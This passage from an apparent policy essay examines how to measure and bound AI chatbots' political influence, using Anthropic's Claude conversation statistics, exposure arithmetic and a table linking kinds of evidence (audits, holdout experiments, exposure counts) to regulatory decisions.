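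Anthropic's figures for political conversations with Claude depend heavily on what counts as political. In one week, about 0.5% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. The broadest figure is more than 500 times the narrowest, so companies would need a common definition before anyone could compare their figures. The figures also cover only the subjects of conversations and don't measure how often Claude's replies took a side.

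A small share of conversations can reach many people. If 0.5% of conversations are political, someone who has 200 conversations a year has a 63% chance of having at least one about politics (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). This assumes that everyone is equally likely to raise politics. A few enthusiasts may instead account for most of these conversations, much as 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts on Twitter. A company therefore has to count people as well as conversations.

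The number of people exposed also limits how large an effect can be. If a chatbot argued for a policy in conversations with 2% of adults, those conversations alone could raise national support by at most two percentage points, even if they changed every mind. If they raised support among those adults by a more realistic five points, and 40% of that effect remained after a month, national support would then be 0.04 points higher. This limit does not account for people who hear the arguments second-hand.

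Such a count would be quick and take fairly little computing, because it needs only a sample of conversations. By comparison, OpenAI's new monitoring, a response to cyber risk, requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a share of 0.5% has a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points, so a doubling would be obvious. The figures would be more credible if independent auditors could repeat the count inside the company's systems. But like an audit, the count would miss topics that nobody had chosen and replies that looked harmless.

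### Matching the evidence to the decision

Some decisions need only evidence of what a company or its chatbot did. Others need an estimate of the effect on people.

| Evidence | Decision it can support | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion test before release | Delay a release or add safeguards | How much influence the model will have in ordinary use |
| Audit of replies | Demand an explanation or reverse an update | How many people it affected |
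| Misuse investigation | Ban accounts | Whether the campaign changed opinion |
| Exposure count | Choose which risks to study first, or rule out a large direct effect | Whether people changed their minds |
| Alarm from opinion polls | Open an investigation | What caused the shift |
| Experiment with a holdout group | Estimate harm, or decide whether a restriction is worth its cost | Effects on society as a whole, or effects that appear after it ends |

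A regulator could combine several of these. For example, it could require a holdout experiment whenever a chatbot argued for the same side of a contested question with more than 5% of its users in a month. The exact threshold would be a matter of judgement, but the regulator would not have to wait for polls to change.

A ban on giving AI systems undisclosed political instructions would be easier to enforce than a ban on harmful influence, because investigators could prove a breach from the instructions and replies alone. They would still need evidence about voters to claim that a breach had changed an election, which Romania's Constitutional Court did not have when it annulled the 2024 vote. Reversing an update to an AI system is a much smaller step than cancelling nine million votes, and a company can restore the update if the suspicion proves wrong. It is therefore reasonable to reverse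 an update based on an audit, before anyone knows whether the update has changed anyone's opinion.
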